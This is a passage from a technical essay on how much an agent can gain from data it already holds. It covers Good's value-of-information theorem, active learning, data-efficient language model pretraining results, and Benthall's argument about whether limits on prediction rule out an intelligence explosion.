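In the first row, the agent would switch if the loss turned out to be 6 bits and otherwise stay at 10, for an average loss of 8 bits. In the last row, it would keep the current program whatever the result. If running a test is equivalent to adding 1 bit of loss per forecast, only the test in the first row is worthwhile. The agent should therefore prefer to test changes whose effects are uncertain enough that the result could alter its decision, even if it expects them to be harmful on average.

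Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and an agent that estimated the value of every estimate would never finish. Russell and Wefald avoid this by valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This undervalues computations that are useful only in combination. If the agent needs two favourable tests to justify a switch, each test appears worthless on its own, so the agent runs neither.

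The estimates also depend on the agent's probabilities. Suppose it has stored the 100 alternating symbols without examining their order, gives strict alternation a probability of one in a thousand, and has to predict a million more symbols. Checking the order takes 99 comparisons and could save about a million bits, so the agent expects the check to save roughly 1,000 bits. If it gave alternation a probability of zero, it would expect the check to save nothing.

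## What counts as new data, and what is it worth?

An agent that checks the order of its 100 stored symbols receives no new data, because the symbols were already among its inputs. To apply the definition of new data to harder cases, let W be the fact the agent wants to predict, S everything stored on its machine at the start (including its code), and X the item in question. X carries new information about W if

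I(W; X | S) > 0

This means even a predictor that has worked out everything that follows from S would predict W better on average after learning X. If the quantity is zero, X can help only an agent with limited computation, by letting it use information it already has.

### Where the boundary lies

| Source | New information about the environment? |
|---|---|
| Stored records the agent has never read | No |
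| A public archive it can query | Yes, unless it already holds the contents or could calculate them |
| A better sensor | Yes, once there are new readings |
| Random bits | No, unless the same bits helped to produce the record |
| Output of its own simulations | No |
| Result of running its own code | No, except about the machine itself |
| Facts about how its prior was produced | Yes, if they come from outside and bear on how far to trust the prior |

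A record's age doesn't affect whether it counts as new data. An encyclopedia on the agent's disk is part of S even if the agent has never opened it, while the same encyclopedia on a distant server is new data. Reading either copy might take the same effort and improve the agent's predictions equally, but only the server copy raises the data-processing limit, which already accounts for the copy on the disk. A server holding only the digits of π would not raise the limit, since the agent could in principle calculate them.

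A better sensor improves later readings but not the old ones. Testing the old sensor can still be useful. Suppose the three-signal agent learns that its second and third signals were copies of the first. This fact is unrelated to the hidden bit, but when all three signals agree, it lowers the probability the agent should assign to their answer from 64/65 to 4/5. The test for new information therefore has to take S into account. In an extreme case, someone encrypts the hidden bit by flipping it whenever a random key bit is 1. Neither the encrypted bit nor the key alone carries any information about the hidden bit, but together they determine it. Random bits with no such connection to the record can at most speed up some algorithms.

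An agent can use simulations to work out what its model implies, but it must not count the results as observations. After two heads, the two-coin agent gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 4/5. Suppose it picks a coin at random with those odds, simulates 100 flips of it, and updates on them as if they were real. It will become almost certain of whichever coin it picked. Under the probabilities it held before the simulation, its expected loss on the next real flip rises from 0.971 bits to 1.025, which is more than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring all its data and predicting heads with probability 1/2.

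Running a program to calculate a digit of π provides no new data about the environment. But how long the run takes depends on the processor's temperature and on what else the machine is doing, so an agent that wants to predict its own future speed gets new data by timing itself.

The origin of a prior is the hardest case. Suppose the lock agent starts with about half its weight on one of the 1,024 settings, and thinks its programmers were equally likely to have picked that setting by inspecting the lock or by rolling dice. It should become almost certain of the setting if they say they inspected the lock, and return to equal weights if they say they rolled dice. Their answer is worth about 1 bit on average, and in Benthall's scheme any improvement from it would count as a gain from data. If the answer was instead in a comment in the agent's own code, reading it would only let the agent use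 information it already had.

### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's 1967 proof that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before choosing an act.

Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and let exactly one of the results E₁, E₂, … occur. Result k contributes the following amount to the expected utility of act j:

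f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

An agent that acts without observing has to choose one act for all the results, so the best it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Let j* be the act that achieves this. An agent that observes first can choose a different act after each result. By Bayes' rule, the expected utility of act j after result k is f(j, k)/P(Eₖ), so the agent chooses the act with the highest f(j, k). It therefore expects

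Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ Σₖ f(j*, k) = maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The inequality holds because the largest value of f(j, k) for any given k is at least f(j*, k). The two sides are equal only if j* is still a best choice after every possible result.

The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, so true evidence can still leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so without more information the person stays in. Suppose the person can first check whether it is raining. If it isn't, going out is worth 10 on average, so the expected value of checking first is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 = 9.33. But if it turns out to be windy, the person goes out and gets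 6 instead of 8.

Ramsey proved before Good that an agent can expect to benefit from free knowledge. His proof is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note left unpublished when he died in 1930. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's theorem to cases where the agent is unsure what it observed.

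If the acts are forecasts and the utility is minus the log loss, the expected gain equals the mutual information between the observation and W, calculated from the agent's own probabilities. Pettigrew explains that the agent can expect this gain and still prefer its own probabilities to any other specific ones, because a plan to observe and update is not a single distribution.

Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has, by counting the act of consulting a record of that evidence as an observation. An agent therefore has the same kind of reason to open an unread file as to look out of the window, but only looking out of the window can raise its data-processing limit.

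### When free information hurts

Besides free data, the theorem requires three conditions that London and Mohseni (2025) list in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*: the agent's acts must not affect which state of the world is true, the agent must follow through on its plans, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Pettigrew shows that people who dislike gambling on unknown odds may pay to avoid learning something.

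*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which free information is worse than none. Learning who the villain is may spoil a crime novel, because the information changes the value of reading it. In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would choose if they had no evidence about the contents, and puts $1 in that box. The person can read a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. Someone who doesn't read the note can expect to get the dollar, while someone who reads it will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

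Gathering data can leave an agent worse off, because other people may respond to what it knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that this happens in some games where someone gathers facts before hearing from a better-informed party.

### Two more signals

The agent that received three 80% signals about a hidden bit can guess correctly at most 89.6% of the time, however it rewrites itself. The table shows how this limit changes with more signals of the same quality.

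| Signals | Best accuracy | Information, in bits | Lowest average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 89.6% | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.764 | 0.236 |

With five signals, the best guess is the majority value. It is right when three, four or five signals are right, which has probability 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942.

The fourth signal reduces the log loss but doesn't improve accuracy. If the first three split two to one, the favoured value has a probability of 4/5. A fourth signal changes this to 16/17 if it agrees and to 1/2 if it disagrees, so the original guess is never worse than the alternative. This is consistent with Good's theorem, in which the gain is zero when no result would make the original choice a mistake.

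*Informational Substitutes* (2017) relates such cases to the shape of the curve that gives an agent's best achievable expected utility as a function of its probabilities. This curve is convex. For accuracy, it is a V with its lowest point at 1/2, and an observation has value only if it could move the agent from one arm to the other. For log loss, the curve bends everywhere, so any observation that changes the probabilities has value.

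Suppose extra signals are worth getting only if they add more than 1 percentage point of accuracy per signal. The fourth and fifth signals together add 4.6 points, so the agent should get both. But if it values one signal at a time, it will conclude that the fourth is worthless and stop at three. Russell and Wefald's method of valuing single computations has the same weakness.

### Choosing what to observe

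The agent did not choose those signals. An agent that can choose its observations may learn much more from the same number of them. Suppose a material's melting point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale, and each experiment shows whether the material melts at a given temperature.

After n experiments at random temperatures, the melting point lies in a gap between the highest temperature at which the material stayed solid and the lowest at which it melted. The average width of this gap is 2/(n + 2), or 0.091 after 20 experiments. If the agent always tests the middle of the remaining gap, each result halves it, so the width after n experiments is 2^−n, or less than one millionth after 20. An agent testing at random would need about two million experiments to do as well. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels (known answers for particular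 cases), but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

A yes/no answer provides at most 1 bit. A test in the middle of the gap provides the full bit because both answers are equally likely. Most random tests fall outside the gap, where the agent can already predict the answer, so 20 of them provide only 3.8 bits on average.

A better inference rule helps much less. If an agent has 20 random results and estimates the melting point as the lower end of the gap, it can halve its average error by switching to the middle, but no inference rule can narrow the gap. If the agent had rewritten its testing policy before running the 20 experiments, the gap would have been about 95,000 times narrower. Rewriting the policy improves the agent's predictions only once the new results arrive.

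Benthall's four factors leave out this kind of change. The policy for choosing observations is part of the agent's code, so the agent can improve it without outside help, but the benefit comes from the data it then collects. How hard it is to get better data therefore depends on both the agent's program and the environment.

Choosing the tests can also reduce the number of answers an ordinary learning algorithm needs. *Activized Learning* (2011) uses a binary search to label a list of examples, then gives the list to such an algorithm. With 20 answers, it can label 524,288 examples on a line. This matters because labelling can take a lot of work. Zhu reports that labelling ImageNet's roughly 15 million pictures took almost 49,000 people more than two years.

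Gains this large usually require simple patterns and little noise. If the material changes colour only within a band one thousandth of the range wide, every test outside the band gives the same answer and rules out very little, so the agent needs about 500 tests on average to find the band. *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedbacks* (2021) describes a similar case, in which the boundary between two classes separates only a small fraction of the possible examples from the rest, and choosing the examples barely helps.

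If each experiment gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, it provides at most 0.278 bits, so gaining 20 bits takes at least 72 experiments on average. The agent also has to repeat tests, since it can no longer discard half the range after one answer. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) repeatedly tests three points in the remaining interval until there is enough evidence to be confident about some of them. It uses three because one could lie so close to the boundary that its answers are nearly random. According to Zhu, when noise is high enough, choosing the examples gives no improvement over random sampling. Zhu restores the large reduction in the number of examples needed by letting the predictor abstain from difficult cases, with a penalty slightly below that of a random guess.

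Chosen observations do not form a representative sample. If the melting point is 0.9, the material melts in 9 of the first 20 experiments in the binary search, although it melts over only a tenth of the range. An agent that treated the experiments as a random sample would estimate that the material melts over 45% of the range. The agent that chose the temperatures knows how it chose them, so it won't make this mistake.

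### Biased samples

Benthall gives no example of how a biased sample can make a correct update worsen predictions, but the two-coin case provides one. Suppose the coin is tails-heavy, and the agent hears about the flips from someone who reports every head but only one tail in four, without saying how many flips there were. Out of every 12 flips, about 4 are heads and 8 are tails, so the agent hears of about 4 heads and 2 tails. Two thirds of the reported flips are heads, as the agent would expect from the heads-heavy coin.

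An agent that treats the reports as a complete record will become almost certain of the wrong coin. Its average loss per actual flip will rise from 1 bit under its original prior to 1.252 bits, and more reports will only make it more confident. By contrast, if the agent happens to see two heads from a tails-heavy coin, further unfiltered flips will correct its belief.

The agent computed its posterior correctly, but its likelihoods were wrong because they accounted for the coin but not for the person reporting the flips. If the agent knows the reporting rule, it can correct them by expecting heads in 2/3 of reports from the tails-heavy coin and 8/9 of reports from the heads-heavy one. It will then settle on the right coin. On average, a reported flip then provides 0.25 bits of evidence for the true coin, compared with 0.33 bits for an unfiltered flip.

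The same remedy works for sources that mislead deliberately. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an investigator thinks three executives are equally likely to have committed a fraud. The chief executive's assistant knows who did it. If either of the other two is guilty, the assistant will name that person, but if the chief executive is guilty, the assistant will say only that it was one of the other two. An investigator who believes this statement gives the truth a probability of zero, and so risks an infinite log loss. An investigator who knows how the assistant behaves will infer from the vague answer that the chief executive is guilty, and so will identify the culprit every time.

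Pettigrew reports Miriam Schoenfield's result that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, even if the evidence is false, as long as the agent conditions on having received the evidence instead of on its content. Philosophers dispute whether an agent can always follow this rule, because it may not know exactly what evidence it has. A program that logs its inputs can more easily tell what evidence it received, but it still needs accurate probabilities for what the source would report in each situation.

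Knowing the bias doesn't help if the filter has removed all the relevant information. If the person never reports tails, both coins produce only reports of heads, so the reports can't distinguish them. Partial knowledge of the bias keeps the agent from being misled but doesn't tell it which coin it has. Suppose the agent thinks the reports are equally likely to be complete or to leave out three tails in four, whichever coin it has. After thousands of reports, two thirds of them heads, two explanations will fit equally well: a heads-heavy coin with complete reports and a tails-heavy coin with missing tails. The agent will therefore predict 1/2 and lose 1 bit per flip, as it did at the start. Further reports would leave the odds even, but thirty flips that the agent watched itself would typically favour the right coin by about a thousand to one.

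## How much have learning systems gained from a fixed dataset?

Most learning programs could learn more from the data they already have. Since 2025, several groups have held the training data fixed and changed only the training procedure, to measure how much more language models can learn from the same text.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Researchers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that define the network, to lower its log loss on a body of text. They then measure its log loss on held-out text from the same source. An epoch is one pass through the training text. The losses below use natural logarithms, so each unit equals 1.44 bits per token.

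### 200 million tokens and unlimited computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. Their baseline followed the usual practice of enlarging the network and repeating the text. Both steps improved predictions at first and then made them worse, probably because the networks began to fit chance patterns in the training text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the baseline's best loss on held-out text was 3.75.

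They then strengthened the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step to reduce memorisation. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for a single network. Next they tried ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the single-network limit. The estimated limit for ensembles, as both the number and size of the networks increase, was 3.17.

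To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues trained the baseline on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the curve

loss = A / D^α + E

where D is the number of tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. By this curve, the baseline would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. If two procedures have the same α and E, the better one is worth the same factor at every dataset size:

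factor = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

The fitted exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors were between 1.89 and 1.96. With an exponent of about 0.235 and a floor of about 1.9, the two procedures are 1.85 and 1.27 above the floor, and (1.85/1.27)^(1/0.235) is about 5.

Because the exponent is so small, a moderate fall in loss is equivalent to having many times more data. Reducing the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 nats per token cuts 0.84 bits from the original 5.41, which is about 31% of the distance to the floor. Closing the rest of the gap would take more text or a better procedure than any of these.

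The factors of 2.29 and 5.17 are extrapolations to models that nobody trained. Among the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single network was equivalent to having 2.09 times the data, and an average of five networks was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data.

An agent with limited memory could keep most of the gain from an ensemble. The researchers had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained one new network on a mixture of that text and the original text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of the same size as its members. The new network, also of that size, reached 3.36, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

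Their largest reported factor, 17.5, comes from further training of an existing model on mathematical text. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one network trained on 73 billion. But the factor partly reflects a difference in tuning, because the larger run used its designers' original settings. Better settings alone raised a single network's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

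### Later experiments and an open contest

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same text for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on new text, but further repetition quickly loses value. Muennighoff's group kept weight decay at its usual setting, so some of that decline came from the training procedure rather than the data.

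Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started from a baseline with strong weight decay. They also trained each network on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. This lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317 for networks with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens. They estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

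The same paper shows how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. Other groups had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, beat ordinary ones when data are scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model scored 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88 (lower is better). With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, scoring 3.42 to the diffusion model's 3.48.

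In February 2026 the company Q Labs opened a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in which entrants train on 100 million tokens and the lowest held-out loss wins. On the track with almost no limit on computation, the record loss fell from 3.402 to 3.126 in nine days. Averaging eight networks accounted for half of the drop, and the rest came from changes to the network's design, longer training, and having each network learn from the one before it.

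Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, developed a way to build an ensemble for the same task with less compute. They trained each of two networks for 64 cycles of two epochs. Each cycle starts with large training steps that move the network away from its current solution. The steps then shrink so that the network settles into a new one, and the program saves a copy. After a warm-up, each copy also learns to match its predecessor's probabilities. Finally, the program fits a weight for each of the 128 copies, using text that none of them trained on.

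Eight separately trained networks had a loss of 3.048 after a total of 256 epochs. The new method reached 3.003 with the same number of epochs, and 2.987 with 960.

Another approach uses a language model to rewrite the training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. A network trained on both the originals and the rephrasings predicted ordinary web text better, with a loss of 3.41 instead of 3.55. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them worked even better. But Llama had learned from a far larger body of text, so this was not a closed system. The group expects a similar benefit if the rephrasing model learns only from the same data, given enough data and computation, but it did not train such a model.

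| Change | Training tokens | Compared with | Held-out loss | Equivalent factor of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, networks of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million | Usual recipe, 3.75 | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| The same with unlimited ensembles (extrapolated) | 200 million | Usual recipe, 3.75 | 3.17 | 5.17 |
| Hidden tokens | 100 million | Strong weight decay, 3.347 | 3.317 | About 1.3 |
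| Rephrasings by an outside model | 200 million | Strong weight decay, 3.55 | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| Explanations by an outside model | 200 million | Strong weight decay, 3.55 | About 3.34 | 1.80 |
| Eight networks, 256 epochs in total | 100 million | Nanochat recipe | 3.048 | About 10 |
| Weighted copies, 256 epochs | 100 million | Nanochat recipe | 3.003 | About 12 |
| Weighted copies, 960 epochs | 100 million | Nanochat recipe | 2.987 | About 12.9 |

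The factors in different rows are not directly comparable. The last three look large because Nanochat, an openly available training program, is a weaker baseline than a recipe tuned for repeated text.

### Where the gains level off

Nearly four times as much training raised the last method's factor only from 12 to 12.9. Simple rephrasing stopped helping at around 32 versions per document, but the inserted explanations still helped slightly at that point.

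How the gains change with dataset size is less clear. Kim and colleagues' 2025 curves suggest a constant factor, with ensembles keeping an estimated advantage of more than five times at every size they tried. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that, in networks of 14 to 600 million parameters, substituting computation for data yields less as models and datasets grow. It estimates how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one and doesn't cover ensembles, so the two results could both be right. All these datasets are far smaller than the trillions of tokens used to train commercial language models.

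Training time can also run out before a system has learned all it can from the data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that reaching the best result on a fixed dataset can take an impractical number of training steps, which have to run one after another, so more processors can't replace them all.

### Self-play with known rules

A board game, unlike text, comes with a complete description of the process that produced it. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Someone who has only read the rules might give the first player an even chance with 21 stones, which is a log loss of 1 bit. A player who faces four stones loses against perfect play, because any move leaves between one and three for the opponent to take. The same is then true of eight stones, twelve, and every other multiple of four. With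 21 stones, the first player can therefore win by taking one and leaving 20. Working this out reduces the log loss to zero without observing any games.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, did something similar for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which have too many positions to work through. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used these suggestions to look ahead. The network then learned to predict the move the search had ranked highest and the result of the game. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so each round gave the network a better example to imitate. After about 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

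When the two-coin agent treated its own simulated flips as observations, its predictions got worse, because the flips were generated from its guess about the coin. AlphaZero's simulator applied the actual rules of chess, so its simulated games were real games. Those rules determine the outcome of perfect play from every position, so AlphaZero needed only computation to work it out. But the rules don't determine which opening a particular opponent will choose, and no amount of self-play would reveal that. If the programmers had entered a rule incorrectly, AlphaZero would have learned to play very well under the incorrect rule instead of learning chess.

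Since 2025, researchers have applied self-play to reasoning. In Absolute Zero, a system from that year, a language model writes small programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and an interpreter runs the code to determine the right answers. The interpreter defines what each program does, just as the rules of chess define which moves are legal. Researchers call such training "zero-data" because people supply no puzzles, but the language model has already learned from a large amount of human text.

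In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves and found that the gains depend on how reliably the results can be checked. Training on self-generated material works for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, but deteriorates where they can't. The survey cites a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revising drafts mainly improved fluency and style. Accuracy improved less, and less consistently, and the revised texts moved towards the reviser's habits. One person sorted the surveyed papers, largely by automatic rules, so the survey is better evidence that the general pattern exists than of how large it is.

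### Training on one's own outputs

Without a check, a model might still generate text and train a successor on it. Zenil and colleagues use a short derivation to show why this alone gives no reason to expect improvement. Let Q be the model's distribution and R its successor's. If the successor trains on unlimited samples from Q, its average log loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The KL term is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the two-coin agent predicts heads with probability 3/5, a successor that learns perfectly from its simulated flips will also predict 3/5, whichever coin is on the table.

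When each generation of a model copies the frequencies in a limited number of samples, N, from the one before, its predictions drift from the original distribution. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random draws differ, and show that each generation multiplies it by 1 − 1/N on average. A model that starts with a fair coin and uses 100 samples each time loses half its diversity in about 69 generations. It eventually becomes certain of heads or of tails, and its log loss becomes infinite if the other side comes up. An outcome missing from one generation's samples can never return, so rare events tend to disappear first.

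In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues widely publicized this kind of degradation under the name "model collapse". It is a particular risk when generated data replace the original data. Zenil and colleagues report that studies have found that keeping the real data in the training set can prevent the damage.

They illustrate the effect with a model in which each successor is a mixture:

new distribution = α × P + (1 − α) × old distribution

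Here P is the true process and α is its share in that generation. With a constant share of 10%, less than a tenth of the original error remains after 22 generations. The error still disappears if the share shrinks towards zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever.

A closed agent has only its record, however, so it can't mix in new data from the true process. If a coin lands heads two times in three but came up heads in 60 of the 100 recorded flips, retaining those flips will pull every successor's predictions towards 60%. This keeps the predictions from drifting, but it can't correct the sampling error in the record.

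An independent check on a model's answers changes what its successor learns. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set in 20% of its attempts, and a program can recognise correct answers. A successor that trains only on the answers that pass, and reproduces them exactly, will solve those problems every time. This gain comes from computation if the agent already has the checking program, such as a proof checker, whereas a check by laboratory experiment gives the agent new data.

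In some experiments, a successor improved without any such check. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues trained a network of 300 million parameters on the original text and text generated by another network of the same size. Its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained in the ordinary way. The data-processing inequality allows this improvement because the first network had not extracted everything from the original text, and its successor was trained on that text too. Kim and colleagues remark that the inequality seems to rule the improvement out.

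One explanation, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, is that a network tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in its data. A successor with a different random start learns others and also picks up its predecessor's patterns from the generated text, so it acts like a small ensemble. This fits the 2026 result that the benefits of this method do not add to those of an ensemble. Mandal and colleagues point out that a predecessor can also pass on its probabilities for words that did not occur, which indicate what else was plausible. When they left out the step in which each copy learns from the last, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

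### What the researchers contributed

The main weakness of this evidence is that people chose the procedures and the programs did not rewrite themselves. Information from outside the training set also influenced the choices, because people compared alternatives on held-out text and knew what had worked on other datasets.

Repeated use of the held-out text can exaggerate a gain, as it does when an agent tests many worthless candidates, but here the effect is probably small. The contest's held-out set contains 10 million tokens. If the losses on individual tokens vary by about 3 units and are roughly independent, chance moves the average by about 0.001, and the best of 1,000 worthless changes would appear to gain about 0.003, far less than the 0.276 by which the contest record fell. Kim and colleagues also ran their 2025 models on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning only after choosing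 their procedures, and the models with lower loss did better on those too.

Strong weight decay works roughly like a prior that favours small parameters, so in Benthall's scheme the researchers improved a prior. An agent could do the same by holding back a twentieth of its own text and comparing several strengths of weight decay on it. An ideal agent would instead give each strength a prior probability and update those probabilities on all of its text.

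Experience with other datasets is harder to replace. Q Labs built its baseline on Nanochat, whose design borrows from an earlier contest in fast training, and took its approach to weight decay from the 2025 Stanford study. Those designs came out of many experiments on other text. The published results show how much better a program can predict from the same 100 million tokens once it has the improved procedure. A program that started with only those tokens and the old recipe would have to find the improvements itself, and the results don't show how long that would take or how many it would miss.

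Language models are also only loosely Bayesian. An ensemble resembles a Bayesian mixture, but Kim and colleagues gave every network equal weight and averaged log probabilities instead of probabilities. Mandal and colleagues averaged probabilities but chose the weights to minimise the loss of the combined prediction. Those weights are closer to a predictively oriented posterior than to an ordinary one.

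Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on digit sequences generated by simple programs. They compared each model with a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gave this predictor a prior weight of 0.1 could never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

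## Does the limit on prediction rule out rapid self-improvement?

Benthall used the limit on prediction to argue that a machine is unlikely to set off an "intelligence explosion" by rewriting itself. The limit is real, but it doesn't determine how far a machine could improve before reaching it, or how quickly. It also applies only to a machine that gets no new data.

### Bostrom's equation

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In Bostrom's equation, it depends on how optimization power, O, and recalcitrance, R, change as intelligence, I, grows:

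dI/dt = O / R

Suppose outside researchers supply a constant amount of optimization power, b, and the system adds an amount proportional to its own intelligence, so that O = aI + b. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, the solution is

I(t) = (I₀ + b/a) × e^(at/k) − b/a

where I₀ is the starting intelligence. This is exponential growth. If I₀, a, b and k are all 1 and t is in years, intelligence reaches 296 after five years and about 44,000 after ten. High recalcitrance only slows this down. With k = 10, the system still reaches 296, but after fifty years.

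Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, for example because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line, as cI + d, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As intelligence increases, the growth rate approaches a/c. The system then gains about the same amount every year, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

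He says that the rate approaches a/c from below when all four numbers are positive, but b/d must also be less than a/c. The table shows three systems with a limiting rate of 2.

| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Growth rate at I = 1 | At I = 9 | At I = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2I + 1 | I + 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| 2I + 2 | I + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2I + 6 | I + 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.04 |

In the last row, outside researchers do most of the early work, so growth starts fast and slows down. The mistake doesn't affect Benthall's conclusion, because growth in all three rows is linear in the long run. But linear growth can be rapid. If a/c were 1,000, the system would eventually gain almost 1,000 times its starting intelligence every year.

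### From prediction to intelligence

To estimate recalcitrance, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in every domain, including self-improvement. Some of the abilities that worry Bostrom, such as hacking and manipulating people, also depend partly on prediction. Benthall reasons that if prediction is very hard to improve, a machine can't set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

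The equation doesn't support this step. It gives exponential growth when recalcitrance is high but constant, so Benthall needs recalcitrance to rise as the system improves. For accuracy and speed, two of his four factors, he shows only that it becomes infinite at the limit. For data and hardware, he says that it would rise if each further improvement took more effort to find, but that this depends on the environment.

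Benthall calls his point about rising recalcitrance "not a decisive argument against intelligence explosion" and repeats the caveat in his conclusion. He still thinks that many systems competing for resources is a more likely outcome, and that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more than algorithm designers.

### How far away is the ceiling?

When Benthall shared the paper online in 2017, several readers agreed that growth must eventually stop but objected that the limit need not be near human ability. One pointed out that mould in a refrigerator and a nuclear explosion both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but at very different sizes.

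Logistic growth, a standard model of growth towards a ceiling, illustrates the objection. Suppose a system starts at 1 and its intelligence follows

dI/dt = 0.693 × I × (1 − I/ceiling)

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so intelligence doubles every year while it is far below the ceiling.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
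| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 2.00 |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the system passes 500 after about ten years, and its growth is almost indistinguishable from unlimited growth for the first five. In Bostrom's terms, its recalcitrance is 1/(1 − I/1,000). This rises by only 11% while intelligence increases a hundredfold, doubles by the time intelligence reaches 500, and becomes infinite at 1,000. With a ceiling of 2, recalcitrance also becomes infinite at the ceiling, so this fact doesn't tell us whether the ceiling is 2 or 1,000.

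However, the limit could be close. A system might rewrite a program to run 10% faster than the best human version when even unlimited computation could raise the gain only to 11%. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that the current growth of generative AI will level off well short of superhuman ability, and that rapid progress will resume only once developers add capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. It also argues that every self-reinforcing process in the Earth's history has reached some limit, since the planet still exists in its present form. But a process can have large effects before it reaches its limit, as cyanobacteria did when they helped fill the atmosphere with oxygen.

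The ceiling also varies by task. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved, so extra intelligence could not improve on the best play. He leaves open whether an early or an advanced system would improve faster, since the early one has more easy improvements left and the advanced one is better at finding them. He adds that the answer may depend on whether one measures absolute or percentage gains. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 1,000, the percentage gain is highest at the start, while the absolute gain peaks at 173 units a year, when the system reaches half the ceiling.

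The experiments on fixed datasets show that language models can improve as much as they would from training on several times as much text, but they don't show the limit for intelligence in general.

### How fast would recalcitrance have to rise?

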